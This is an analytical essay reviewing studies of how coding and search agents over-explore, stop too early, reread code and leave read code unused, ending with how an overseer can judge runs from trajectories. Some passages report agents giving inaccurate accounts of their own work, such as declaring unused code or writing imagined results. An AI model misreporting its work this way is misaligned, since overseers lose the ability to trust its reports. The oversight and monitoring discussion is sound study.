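Cutting the runs short did not, on its own, reliably teach the agents to stop. When the researchers left out the added message and its extra weight, Qwen3 still made 26% to 31% fewer calls after training on its own runs, but Ministral's call count barely changed. After training on shortened expert runs, Ministral made 10% to 15% more calls than after training on the full ones. An agent seems to need training examples that show the decision to stop.

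### Learning to search too long

Imitating the expert's full runs increased the number of calls in every case, by 13% to 25% for Qwen3 and by 52% to 61% for Ministral. Choi and colleagues conclude that a model learns to over-explore from the expert it imitates. The forced answers support this, since their scores levelled off partway through the expert's runs too.

Qwen3 searched more after imitation, and its score on SWE-QA rose from 36.5 to 52.8. But it also learned how the expert writes answers, so the extra calls may explain little of the gain. The clearest sign of a harmful habit is Ministral's result on SWE-QA-Pro, where it made 61% more calls and scored slightly worse. After imitation, Ministral reached the step limit on about 40% of questions, and on 6% to 7% of questions it failed to produce a valid answer even when forced to. A search that suits Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be too long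 for a much smaller model limited to a context of 32,000 tokens.

Reaching the limit also helps explain why Ministral scored higher when trained on shortened expert runs than on full ones. Across both models and both benchmarks, agents trained with JET on expert runs reached the limit 43% to 62% less often than agents trained to imitate the full runs.

### How reliable is the marked step?

The marked step depends on small differences between noisy scores. Each score is an average over only three answers, and no person checked the marks. Suppose an agent's answers are equally good after each of its last 20 steps. Any of those steps could have the highest average by chance, so the mark will fall about ten steps too late on average, and the method will underestimate over-exploration. If the answers are still slowly improving, an early step can score highest by chance, and the mark will come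 too early. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also exaggerates how good the answer at that step was, which makes the final answer look worse by comparison.

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, avoid marking individual runs for a related reason. A model can reach a right answer by faulty reasoning, or switch between right and wrong answers as it reads more, so they look at how a whole set of answers changes as models search more. On general knowledge questions, the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini rose sharply with the first search, peaked at around seven searches and levelled off, while costs kept rising. For the same reason, the average curves in *JET* are more trustworthy than its marks on individual runs.

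Another possible explanation for a plateau on the expert's runs is that the 8B model, which wrote the forced answers from what Claude Sonnet 4.5 had read, couldn't use the later material, even if a stronger model could have. The reference answer was Claude's final answer, which drew on the whole run and should, if anything, have favoured later steps.

Qwen3's results on SWE-QA suggest that this explanation is partly right. Training on shortened expert runs with the added message lowered its score by 5.3 points compared with imitating the full runs. The largest drop, 2.2 points, was in completeness. When trained on shortened runs without the message, Qwen3 searched almost as long as after full imitation and scored only one point lower. So at least some of the calls that JET removed were probably useful to the trained model, though the original Qwen3 would have had less use for them.

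Whether information is sufficient therefore depends on which model has to use it. Choi and colleagues also asked GPT-6 Luna after every step whether the agent had read enough. This halved the number of calls by the Qwen3 agent that had imitated full runs, but its score on SWE-QA fell from 52.8 to 48.4. GPT-6 Luna may have been right that the text contained the answer, while the smaller model needed more help to find it. These checks also made the original agents more expensive to run, even though they made fewer calls.

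These results come from two small models, one programming language and one training run per setting. The agents only had to explain code. Someone who has to fix the code may need to see tests and callers that add nothing to an explanation.

### Stating a budget

Telling an agent how many calls it may make doesn't always shorten its search. Choi and colleagues tried this with Budget Tracker, which displays the used and remaining calls after every step. With a stated budget of 29 calls, Qwen3 made 44% more calls on SWE-QA-Pro and scored slightly lower. Ministral's number of calls hardly changed.

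The likely reason is the accompanying advice, which told the agent to explore broadly while at least 70% of the budget remained, with three to five searches in a turn, and to narrow the search later. Qwen3 had averaged 18 calls without a budget, so a budget of 29 would have encouraged it to make more.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built the tool for the opposite problem, agents that stop searching too early. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, they studied agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. Allowed 100 searches and 100 page visits per question, Gemini 2.5 Pro used an average of 14 searches and looked at one or two pages. It often stopped because it concluded that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck. Displaying the budget raised its accuracy on one benchmark from 12.6% to 14.6%.

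Budgets can also restrain coding agents, as Zhuo and Liu's budget of 12 turns did. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) reports that agents tended to use up their allowance exploring and then submit nothing, until the researchers showed them how many commands they had used. These studies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the number itself. But an agent that treats a budget as a target will search more when the budget is large and less when it is small, which would account for most of the results. A forager following the theory would treat a budget only as a limit.

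### Working on after the tests pass

Yang and colleagues examined a later stage, when an agent has already changed the code and the project's tests pass. They recorded about 6,000 runs of eight open models on issues from SWE-bench Verified, then replayed the commands and checked the code change after each step against the benchmark's hidden tests.

The study's main model, Qwen3.6-27B, ran an average of 18 more commands after its first passing test in a simple harness called mini-SWE-agent. This extra work accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs. In 80% to 87% of them, the agent submitted the same code change it had when the test first passed. In a more elaborate harness, SWE-agent, work after the first passing test made up 66% of the cost.

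When the researchers asked the agent at the first passing test whether to submit, it agreed in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases. In most of the cases where it continued, its code change was already correct. Instructing the agent to submit once the relevant tests passed reduced the cost by only 8.4%.

Yet the agent had some reason for caution, because the hidden tests failed in about 30% of runs where its own tests had passed. Stopping at the first passing test saved 24% to 31% of the cost but lowered the success rate by up to 3.9 percentage points. In a repeat experiment, stopping once the same code change had passed twice saved 23% and lowered the success rate by 1 point, though the data couldn't rule out a loss of more than 2 points.

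Yang and colleagues break down the effect of a stopping rule on the success rate as

change in success = −r × u × δ

Here r is the share of runs that the rule stops, u is the share of those runs in which the agent would later have revised its patch, and δ is the share of those revisions that would have turned a failure into a success, minus the share that would have done the reverse. For the rule that waits for two passes, SWE-agent had a u of 40% and a δ of 0.08, so stopping 100 runs would lose about three successes. For mini-SWE-agent, u was 10% and δ was 0.07, so the loss would be less than one. With another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, δ was negative because later revisions broke more than they repaired, so stopping early improved its results.

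This restates the earlier stopping rule, with u × δ as the average improvement that the remaining work would bring. That product varies so much between models and harnesses that no single amount of checking can be right for all of them.

As in *JET*, training worked better than instructions. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on its own runs, cut off at the point where the same code change had passed twice. This lowered costs by about 30%, with an average loss of 1.2 points that the researchers couldn't clearly distinguish from zero. *EET* (2026) also reports savings from ending runs early. With GPT-5-mini, its method lowered costs by 19% in mini-SWE-agent, where the success rate rose slightly, and by 55% in a system called Agentless, where it rose by 7.8 points. The method draws on experience from earlier runs, so some of the improvement may come from better information.

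### Stronger models

Unlike Yang and colleagues, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested several leading commercial models in *Knowing When to Stop*, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They took repair tasks that agents could normally attempt and made some impossible without outside help, for example by making the source folder read-only. A program then marked the step at which the agent had seen enough evidence to know it needed help, such as a refused edit followed by a refused attempt to change the folder's permissions.

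On average across eight models, the agents had this evidence after 7.5 steps and then made 38.9 more tool calls. In 34% of runs, they continued to the 80-step limit. Under the rule for ending a search, nearly all of these calls were wasted, because another attempt had almost no chance of helping. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra made only 10 or 11 more calls and never reached the limit, while Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 often did.

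The agents could already end a run by declaring their work unverified. When the researchers also gave them a tool for handing the problem to a person and instructions for using it, the average number of further calls fell to 17.5, and only 6.7% of runs reached the limit. In foraging terms, an animal leaves an empty patch because it has another to go to. An agent that treats success and failure as the only outcomes has less reason to stop, and the new tool gave it an acceptable alternative.

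Fuchs, Katz and Goldberg (2026) describe a strong model that wastes very little in *You Know What I Mean*. They took 400 developer chats in which someone refers vaguely to a bug report or code change, as in "I opened a ticket for this", and asked agents to find the item on GitHub using at most ten tool calls. For each item that at least two models found, they counted how many more calls a model used than the shortest successful run by any model.

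Claude Opus 4.7, running in Claude Code, made 0.25 excess calls on average and found 63% of the items. Gemini 3 Flash made 6.27 excess calls and found 67%. Each percentage has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so chance could explain the four-point difference. Some calls may also look excessive only in hindsight, because the shortest run may have been a lucky guess. But Claude Opus 4.7 got a similar result with far fewer excess calls, so over-exploration isn't inevitable in capable agents. It may still depend on settings, since Anthropic warns that the maximum effort setting for its models may bring diminishing returns and can lead to overthinking.

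### Stopping too early

In the same experiment, between 70% and 92% of the stronger models' failures occurred because the right item never appeared in their results. When it did appear, they usually chose it. Allowing Gemini 3 Flash more calls helped, but with diminishing returns. On a subset of the chats, it found 23% of the items with one call, 64% with six and 74% with 16. An overseer who saw only the average number of excess calls would miss the successes that longer searches made possible.

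Choi and colleagues also tested training that ignores whether the agent has read enough. They cut each of Ministral's own runs at its halfway point and trained the model on the shortened runs. It then made 54% fewer calls, but its score on SWE-QA-Pro fell from 35.8 to 29.7. Cutting at the marked step reduced calls by much less and lowered the score by only one point.

A plausible answer that appears early can end a search prematurely. *CAVEAT* (2026) gave agents shopping tasks in online shops designed to steer them towards worse products. In a hard version, the best product was far down the results. In all 50 of its failures on this version, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped on the first of 88 pages and bought something that met the requirements but was not the best. Many people would do the same, and reading all 88 pages might not be worth the effort. But the agents in these experiments often said they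 had searched enough, whether or not they had searched widely.

Training can lead agents to stop too early or too late. *DoGBench* (2026) cites the SeekBench study, in which search agents trained with reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. *DoGBench* also cites evidence that models may use superficial stopping rules, such as counting turns, instead of checking whether they have found the decisive fact.

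Open-ended work may have no decisive fact to check for. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes agents that had to investigate a research question and write a paper about it. In trial runs, they often explored too little and committed to an approach too quickly. The researchers therefore made the agents wait 48 hours before writing, unless another agent judged that they had explored enough.

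## Why do agents read code they never use?

Better stopping rules remove only the reading at the end of a run. Earlier in the run, agents also open many files that their code changes show no sign of using. To measure how much of this reading was unnecessary, researchers need a standard for which code an agent must see to resolve an issue, and their estimates depend heavily on that standard.

### How much goes unused?

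*ContextBench* (February 2026) has the most detailed figures. It uses 1,136 issues from 66 projects in eight programming languages, favouring hard issues whose fixes touch several places. For each issue, experienced developers marked the *gold context*, the code someone would need to write the fix. They started from the project's own fix and traced outwards to the functions it calls, the classes it builds on and the data it uses. This took about 40 minutes per issue.

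They then gave each gold context to GPT-5, with nothing else from the project. If at least one of five attempts at a fix passed the tests, a second developer removed any code that still looked redundant. If none passed, other developers marked the issue again, for up to two more rounds. The gold contexts average about 460 lines in four files.

While an agent works on an issue, a program logs the code it opens. Before submitting, the agent must also declare which code it used to write its change. The program compares both records with the gold context by file, by function or class, and by line. Let G be the gold context, S all the code the agent saw, and D the code it declared. The symbol ∩ means "lines in both", and the vertical bars count lines:

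recall = |D ∩ G| / |G|

precision = |D ∩ G| / |D|

usage drop = 1 − |D ∩ G| / |S ∩ G|

A fourth measure, redundancy, is the share of each new read that the agent had already opened, averaged over all reads after the first.

Suppose the fix for the Swiss invoices requires 100 lines. An agent reads 400 lines, including 80 of the required ones, and declares 150, including 60 of the required ones. Its recall is 60% and its precision is 40%. Its usage drop is 25%, because it declared only 60 of the 80 required lines it read. Precision excludes the 250 lines that the agent read but didn't declare, so it can make the agent's reading look more selective than it was. Only 20% of the lines it read were required.

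The researchers tested four models in mini-SWE-agent on 500 of the issues. The recall and precision figures here count lines.

| Model | Recall | Precision | Redundancy | Usage drop | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61% | 30% | 0.49 | 0.18 | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | 37% | 0.71 | 0.20 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 53% | 0.56 | 0.43 | 36% |
| Devstral 2 | 40% | 49% | 0.67 | 0.44 | 40% |

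GPT-5 found and declared 61% of the needed lines, but 70% of the lines it declared were outside the gold context. Alternative fixes are unlikely to explain much of that 70%. For 82 issues, the researchers traced gold contexts from two or more working fixes, and the contexts overlapped by 95%. The wording of the request is a more serious problem. It asked for both the code the agent had "used" and the sections it had "examined", so some agents may have listed everything they looked at.

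At the level of lines, only GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured recall over precision, although the researchers conclude that all the models did. The other two declared less of the needed code, but more of what they declared was relevant.

In a typical read, the agent had already opened half or more of the lines. This appears to contradict the prediction that agents seldom reread code that is still in their context. But the redundancy measure identifies code by its location, so it also counts rereading a function to check it after an edit.

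All four models date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. In *StateTape*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined a later agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, on 48 large tasks that each took a project from one version to the next. At 403 points just before an edit, they compared the text in the agent's context with what the edit required. GPT-5.4 labelled the text, and no person had reviewed the labels.

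By this count, 73% of the tokens in the agent's context were unnecessary for the edit, and 59% of the necessary tokens were missing. The missing code was usually one link away from the edit, such as a function that calls the one being changed.

Yu and colleagues divide the unneeded text into three groups:

| Unneeded text | Share of unneeded tokens | Share of all tokens in context |
|---|---|---|
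| Stale (an edit had made it out of date) | 72% | 53% |
| Consumed (it had served its purpose) | 10% | 8% |
| Distractor (it was irrelevant) | 17% | 13% |

Most of the unneeded text was therefore accurate when the agent read it. An agent that reads a function and then rewrites it has used the old version, even though it no longer needs it. The labels also count code as unneeded if only a later edit requires it, and half of these tasks involved at least 21 separate changes.

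The context at the agent's first edit is a better guide to its exploration, because none of it can be stale yet. It held about 5,900 tokens on average, and the edit did not require 4,400 of them. Some of those 4,400 tokens may still have helped the agent choose the edit or make a later one.

### Irrelevant code and forgotten code

Code that an agent reads but never uses may be irrelevant, or it may be relevant code that the agent failed to use. An agent that read less would take in less irrelevant code, but it wouldn't get better at using the relevant code it finds.

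If the usage drop in *ContextBench* also counts lines, a rough estimate is that GPT-5 saw about 74% of the needed lines and declared 61% at the end, while Devstral 2 saw about 72% and declared only 40%. Devstral 2 found almost as much of the needed code as GPT-5 but left out far more of it.

The two models with the largest usage drops also solved the fewest issues. That fits the researchers' view that agents fail because they don't retain what they find, but four models are too few to establish it. The measure also relies on the agents' own declarations, and an agent may use a line without listing it. Devstral 2's declarations are especially doubtful because it often wrote out a whole debugging session in one response, including imagined results. The harness rejected one such response, which contained 107 commands.

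Relevant code can also be left out before it reaches the model. *VITAL-RAG* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied a system that selects snippets of code for a model, which does no searching itself. On 16,490 code-completion tasks, the system's top five snippets included the required code 64% of the time. The complete code made it into the model's 4,096-token input only 40% of the time, because other snippets took up the space. Someone who saw only a record of the selected snippets might think the model had overlooked code that it never fully received.

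### Finding the fault and writing the fix

A gold context traced from a finished fix contains the code someone needs after locating the fault, but it can omit code that helped to locate it. *SWE-Explore* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) based its standard on successful runs instead. For each of 848 issues, the researchers collected at least two runs in which strong models solved the issue, and kept the lines that the models read in every run. A language model then added other passages that seemed essential, and the researchers checked the result by hand.

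These core passages average 1,578 lines in 4.3 files, although the fixes change only 1.4 files on average. The number of files is close to that in *ContextBench*, but the number of lines is more than three times as high. The two benchmarks use different sets of issues, and agents often read in large blocks, so the gap doesn't measure how much code the search required. It does mean the same read could count as unnecessary in one benchmark and essential in the other.

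Agreement between successful runs is also an imperfect test of whether a file is essential. If several models open `message.py` only because the issue misleadingly mentions it, the file will look essential. The manual check should have caught some of these cases.

Zhang and colleagues also asked agents to name the five most relevant passages for each issue. Claude Code named passages in 67% of the core files, but they covered only 15% of the core lines. Codex scored 65% and 19%. The agents may have read much more than they reported. The five-passage limit was not the main obstacle, because the core passages covered 95% of the core lines under the same limit.

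In a further experiment, the researchers hid part of the core code from a model and asked it to write the fix. On easier issues, the success rate stayed low when half or more of the core passages were missing, and rose sharply when three-quarters were present. At that point, filling the remaining space with random code from the project did little harm. With no core code, random code lowered the success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points. On harder issues, changing the context made much less difference.

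Sam-Bodden (2026), in *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, found that a model needed much less code if it was given the right location. The experiment used 70 issues from SWE-bench Verified whose fixes span several files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received code from the files that the real fix changes and wrote its own fix without searching or running anything. It could retry only if its edits did not fit the files.

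| Code the model received | Issues solved | Tokens of code per solved issue |
|---|---|---|
| Whole files | 19 of 70 | 93,700 |
| Code to be edited, with an outline of the rest | 23 of 70 | 26,300 |
| Code to be edited, without the outline | 25 of 70 | 19,300 |

The model did at least as well with the edited code alone as with whole files, at about a fifth of the cost per solved issue. The six extra successes could be due to chance. When Sam-Bodden repeated the cheapest version with identical settings, the number of solved issues fell from 25 to 23, and the result changed for six issues. The shortened versions also had an advantage because removing the rest of the file showed the model where to make the edit.

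Zhang and colleagues' result looks different because they could hide the code that needed editing, while Sam-Bodden always supplied it. Both results are consistent with a fix that requires only a little code once the agent knows where the fault is. If so, much of an agent's reading must help it find the fault or check the diagnosis, and that reading rarely shows up in the code change. Ko and colleagues found that developers also read a lot of code they don't edit.

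### Cheap reading

The diet model predicts that an agent which treats reading as almost effortless will read nearly everything it comes across. *SWE-Pruner* (2026) reports that mini-SWE-agent used 76% of its tokens on reading and about 12% each on running code and editing. In *LoLBench* (2026), which tested 28 agents on large development proposals, locating code accounted for 52% of uncached input tokens. These figures don't show that the agents ignored the effort of reading, since finding the code may be most of the work.

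Zhuo and Liu's experiment is better evidence, because all four of their models read less when they had a budget, so at least some of the reading must have been optional. That reading may still have been useful, since the comparison measured how much the agents read, and a shorter search can miss something.

Reading in large blocks can also save money. In *ContextBench*, GPT-5 read about 119 lines at a time and needed six reads per issue, at a cost of $0.45. Devstral 2 read 12 lines at a time, needed 22 reads, and cost $0.91. The providers' prices differ, so this is only weak evidence, but reading a whole file, including code the agent doesn't need, may cost less than several precise reads because it takes fewer turns.

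*CoACT* (2026) explains that even with caching, the model has to relate every new token to all the text before it, so each token requires more computation as the context grows. But removing old text doesn't always save money. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38% of the tokens in tool outputs raised the bill by 7%, because the agent took extra turns to work out what was missing and read it again.

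### Training for coverage

An agent rewarded only for success has no reason to read selectively. It may also have a reason to read broadly, because missing code did more harm than extra code in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, at least when most of the core passages were already present.

This would explain why GPT-5 declared so much code outside the gold context, but it doesn't explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's narrower declarations. People outside the companies also don't know exactly how these models were rewarded in training. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* found that the harness and the reasoning-effort setting change how agents search, so training isn't the only influence.

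The most direct evidence is about imitation. The small models that Choi and colleagues trained on a stronger model's full runs searched for longer. Nobody seems to have compared coding agents trained with and without a reward penalty for length.

### Misleading cues

Agents sometimes read irrelevant code because a reasonable cue leads them to the wrong place. *CodeGrep* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Django issue in which adding a certain type of database field crashes on SQLite, a common database system. The person who reported it had run into the crash while using another package, so the report mentioned "oauth2", a word that does not appear in Django's own code.

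The agent, a 30-billion-parameter model in a harness called OpenHands, searched for that word anyway. It opened a test file and edited code that controls how Django adds fields. After 74 actions, 13 files and 3.2 million tokens, it had not opened the right file or produced a fix. The researchers then gave the same agent a shortlist of three files that included the right one. It opened that file on its sixth action and finished after 15 actions and 307,000 tokens.

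The agent averaged 23 rounds and 631,000 tokens for each issue it solved on SWE-bench Verified, and Chen and colleagues attribute much of this to searching. Their remedy, CodeGrep, is a separate model trained to search a project and produce a shortlist of files. They compared three versions of it with BM25, a standard formula for matching words, and Jina, a model that matches code by meaning. The researchers measured precision, the share of shortlisted files that were relevant, on a separate set of issues.

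| Source of the shortlist | Precision | Issues solved | Tokens per solved issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shortlist | – | 25.8% | 631,000 |
| BM25 | 0.375 | 25.2% | 763,000 |
| Jina | 0.445 | 25.8% | 587,000 |
| CodeGrep, second version | 0.589 | 26.6% | 584,000 |
| CodeGrep, first version | 0.641 | 27.0% | 627,000 |
| CodeGrep, final version | 0.677 | 27.0% | 514,000 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that a shortlist harms the agent at a precision of 0.375, makes little difference at 0.445, and starts to help somewhere between 0.445 and 0.677. The table supports this only loosely. The first version of CodeGrep had high precision but saved almost no tokens, while Jina, with much lower precision, saved 7%, so something besides precision must affect token use. The highest and lowest success rates are only nine issues apart, a gap that chance could produce.

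The evidence that BM25's shortlist does harm is more convincing. On the 94 issues that the agent solved both with and without it, the shortlist raised token use by 39%. Random code did little harm in Zhang and colleagues' experiment when most of the core code was present, but a wrong file that shares words with the issue is harder to rule out. An agent may have to read it closely and perhaps follow its links.

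Misleading cues therefore explain some of the longest and most expensive searches, but not why an agent reads the same file twice. None of these studies counts how often such cues are the cause.

### Code that drops out of the context

Agents also reread code because it is no longer in their context. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) examined nine runs in which the harness had compacted the agent's context at least once. The agents reread material 61 times, and in 24 of those cases (39%) they had first read it before a compaction. Three runs accounted for 55 of the 61 rereads, while four had none. Compaction evidently doesn't always cause rereading, but it can cause a lot of it. In the worst run, the agent retrieved about 31,600 tokens it had already read.

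Sam-Bodden's study suggests why a summary may not be enough. Given the source code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered 27 of 45 questions about how certain classes behave. Given a plain-English summary instead, it answered four correctly, whether a small model or Sonnet 4.6 itself had written the summary. The summaries were at most 180 tokens long, so fuller ones might work better. But an agent left with only a phrase or two about a function would be sensible to reread the function before editing it.

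Many rereads have no such justification. *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (2026) observes that harnesses don't warn an agent before it rereads a file. The agent would have to notice the repetition from its own context, which gets harder as the context fills up. The paper introduces a tool that records what the agent has read and changed, and blocks redundant commands.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that expensive runs were less accurate than cheaper ones and contained far more repeated views of the same files. Rereading may add cost without improving the answer, but agents may also reread because they are already stuck.

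### Reading that was worth doing

An agent can also have a good reason to read code that turns out to be irrelevant. Suppose an agent has found a plausible fault in `billing/currency.py`, but there is a 20% chance that the real fault lies in `core/orders.py`. A wrong fix would cost 20 points, and looking at the second file costs 1. Assume that the look always settles the question. Its value is

p × L − c = 0.2 × 20 − 1 = 3

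Here p is the chance that the fault is in the second file, L is the loss from a wrong fix, and c is the effort of looking. Looking saves 4 points on average and uses 1, so the agent should look. But four times out of five, the second file is fine, so the agent makes the edit it had already planned, and the code change doesn't show that it read the file.

Over 100 bugs like this one, the agent would lose 100 points by looking and save 400 by avoiding 20 wrong fixes. Someone who judged each look by the final edit would call 80 of them useless, but banning all 100 would leave the agent 300 points worse off.

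Reading a file is worthwhile whenever p is greater than c/L, which is 5% in this example. An agent that correctly read every file with a 6% chance of containing the fault would find nothing 94% of the time. So an agent can have good judgement and still not use almost all of what it reads, particularly when mistakes are serious and reading takes little effort.

The argument doesn't justify unlimited reading. If the agent is 80% sure of its diagnosis, the other files share the remaining 20%, so at most four of them can each have a 5% chance of containing the fault. If ten files have a 2% chance each, looking at any one of them loses 0.6 points on average. Looking is also worth less if the agent might misread the file. If it recognises the fault only half the time, the value of looking at `core/orders.py` falls from 3 points to 1.

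The assumption that a first diagnosis is often wrong is realistic. Yang and colleagues' agent often passed its own tests but failed the hidden ones, although the fault was not always in another file.

*ContextBench* includes a case where an agent would probably have done better by reading more code, including some that it might not have had to change. Django was ignoring a time-zone setting on several database systems. The agent searched for a function that only the MySQL code uses, and the results led it to concentrate on MySQL. It had seen folders for SQLite and Oracle in a listing, and it even reproduced the bug in SQLite, but it fixed only the MySQL code.

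No study has recorded agents' estimates of how likely each file was to contain the fault. This explanation is therefore the hardest to test, and it could easily be used to justify any search.

### How much of it is waste?

*How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) defines waste as anything that could be removed from a run without losing useful work. It includes repeated retrieval of unchanged information but treats detours separately, because exploration is sometimes necessary. This distinction is sensible because an agent that rereads unchanged code still in its context has almost no chance of learning anything new, so the value of the look is close to −c. Rereading may help the model by putting the text at the end of its context, but the evidence here doesn't show such a benefit.

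The amount of pure repetition is uncertain. *ContextBench*'s redundancy scores, from 0.49 to 0.71, overstate waste because they include code that the agent had changed and small overlaps between neighbouring passages. In *Delivery, Not Storage*, rereads made up 11% of the agents' exploratory calls, or about 7% without those that followed a compaction.

Over-exploration is also wasteful on average, even when each call opens a new file. The best available estimate of avoidable searching comes from Choi and colleagues, who removed 11% to 33% of calls by shortening models' own runs. That range probably includes some of the repeated calls. The share could be quite different for a leading model fixing a bug.

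The stale text in Yu and colleagues' study doesn't belong in this total, because the agent may have needed that text when reading it. The waste lies in keeping it afterwards. When an agent finds code it needs and then ignores it, the reading isn't wasted either, because reading less would not have produced a better fix.

A reasonable estimate is that researchers can show between a tenth and a third of an agent's calls to be wasted. Most of the other unused reading is first looks at code that turned out to be irrelevant, made before the agent had a good answer. The outcome of those looks can't show whether they were wise. In the example above, the agent had the same reason for all 100 looks, so the 80 that found nothing were as well judged as the 20 that prevented a wrong fix.

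## What can an overseer learn from the files an agent read?

A trajectory lists the files an agent opened, but it doesn't show what the agent expected to find in them. An overseer who wants to know whether the work is sound has to treat each search and each read as evidence, and most of it is weak. Its strength depends on how much more often it turns up in bad runs than in good ones:

odds of a bad run afterwards = odds beforehand × (share of bad runs with this feature / share of good runs with it)

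A bad run here is one whose code change rests on a wrong or unchecked diagnosis. If 10% of runs are bad, and 85% of bad runs and 80% of good ones include a file that the agent read but never used, then seeing such a file raises the chance that a run is bad from 10% to only 10.6%. If 50% of bad runs but only 10% of good ones skip a file that the fix depends on, then seeing that a run skipped such a file raises the chance from 10% to 36%. These percentages are invented, but studies of real runs suggest a roughly similar difference between unused and skipped files.

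### Opened files

When an agent opens a file, it has the opportunity to use what is in it, but agents often don't, as the usage drop in *ContextBench* showed. The agent may also have read the wrong part of the file. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) collected 345 cases, from 25 open-source projects, of finding the files needed for the next step of a job. The median needed file was 515 lines long. Where Qin and Xie also marked the relevant lines, the median was 27 lines, or about 5% of the file. An agent that reads only the first 200 lines of such a file may miss all the relevant ones, so an overseer should check which lines the agent read as well as which files.

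An agent can read the right lines without understanding them. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) examined 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. All 19 agents failed on 55 of the issues. Twelve of those 55 looked easy because the fix changed at most ten lines in one file and human annotators had estimated that it would take less than an hour. The best agents failed on these even though they opened the right file in all 12 cases and edited it in ten.

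One of the 12 was a bug in Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. On some high-resolution screens, Matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution internally. It then saved the doubled value with the figure, so the resolution doubled again each time someone saved and reloaded it. The real fix was three lines in the code that saves the figure. The agent found the file that needed the fix and understood the doubling, but it edited four other files to try to prevent the doubling. An overseer who checked only whether the agent had opened the needed files would have approved this run. The newest model in the study was Claude Opus 4.5, so current agents may make fewer mistakes of this kind, but a list of opened files wouldn't reveal the mistakes they still make.

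### Long searches

Whether a long search suggests trouble depends on what it is compared with. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs were 13% to 83% longer than successful ones, according to Mehtiyev and Assunção. They found the same pattern for each of the 19 agents they studied, with failed runs 14% to 112% longer. But the pattern reversed when they compared different agents on the same issue. On the 416 issues that some agents solved and others didn't, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6.

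Both findings can be true because hard issues take longer and also defeat agents more often. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 easy issues and 100 hard ones:

| Agent | Easy issues | Hard issues |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 30 steps each, 90% solved | 60 steps each, 50% solved |
| Hasty | 25 steps each, 70% solved | 50 steps each, 20% solved |

The careful agent's failures average 55 steps and its successes 41, because most of its failures are on hard issues. But among runs on easy issues by any agent, successes average 28 steps and failures 26, because the careful agent takes more steps and accounts for more of the successes. An overseer can therefore infer from a long run mainly that the issue was hard.

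The files an agent is given at the start can also lengthen its search. In a small experiment with 45 cases, Qin and Xie asked Codex, running GPT-5.5, to choose the files needed for a job. When it started with no files, it made an average of 3.7 tool calls and reached a needed file in 23 cases. When it started with a few irrelevant files chosen at random, it averaged 8.5 calls and reached a needed file in 33 cases. Each case was run only once, so the exact gain is uncertain, but the longer searches seem to have helped the agent find needed files.

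### Patterns within a run

The way an agent's steps follow one another might be a better guide than length. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) divided 120 runs by three agents into 2,822 steps, each with a thought, an action and a result, and labelled by hand how these parts were connected. For example, they recorded "no influence" if an agent obtained search results and then did something that didn't reflect them.

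| Agent | Results with no influence on the next action: successes | The same in failures | Repeated actions: successes | The same in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 0.9% | 6.5% | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| OpenHands | 2.7% | 5.3% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| AutoCodeRover | 21.7% | 27.2% | 0.0% | 7.3% |

Both features were more common in failures for all three agents. But even in successful runs, AutoCodeRover ignored more than a fifth of its results in its next action, so an overseer would need to know what is normal for a particular agent before drawing conclusions. The labels also cover only consecutive steps, so they would miss a result that an agent uses much later. The sample had only about ten successful runs per agent, and RepairAgent used GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model.

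Abrupt changes of direction were more common in successful RepairAgent runs than in failed ones, at 26% of consecutive actions compared with 17%. In one OpenHands run, the agent read the same part of Django for six steps, then broke the repetition by switching to reproducing the bug. A reviewer who expected each step to follow from the last would have rated such runs lower.

Mismatches between thought and action look more serious. The agent took at least one action that didn't match its thought in 12 of RepairAgent's 30 failed runs, but in only one of its ten successful runs. In one case, it had a plausible fix and set out to refine it, but submitted an empty change instead. The correct fix was available at step 6, and the confusion lasted until step 38. Run length explains part of the gap, though, because failed runs averaged 40 steps and successful runs 22, which gave the agent more chances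 to slip in the failed runs. Successful runs had mismatches in 0.8% of steps, and at that rate about 27% of 40-step runs would contain at least one.

Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest watching an agent's first ten steps. Across 19 agents, those that used more of these steps for editing tended to solve fewer issues (a correlation of −0.78), and those that made their first edit later tended to solve more (a correlation of 0.68). They propose a monitor that flags runs with early edits before the agent wastes much computation.

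The study's data give a reason to doubt that an alarm for early edits would work well. The six agents examined closely kept the same habits on simple and complex issues. Claude 3 Opus began editing immediately every time, while Claude Sonnet 4 in OpenHands waited until about the tenth step. The alarm would therefore mostly identify weak agents, and an overseer usually knows already which agent is running. It might be of little use for finding which of a strong agent's runs went wrong.

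### Files the agent never opened

If the agent never opened a file that the fix depends on, that is stronger evidence. The agent must have relied on memory, on lines that a search printed, or on a guess. The overseer can check the search output in the trajectory. Memory is plausible for Django but not for a private codebase that the model has never seen, so a guess is often the only remaining explanation there.

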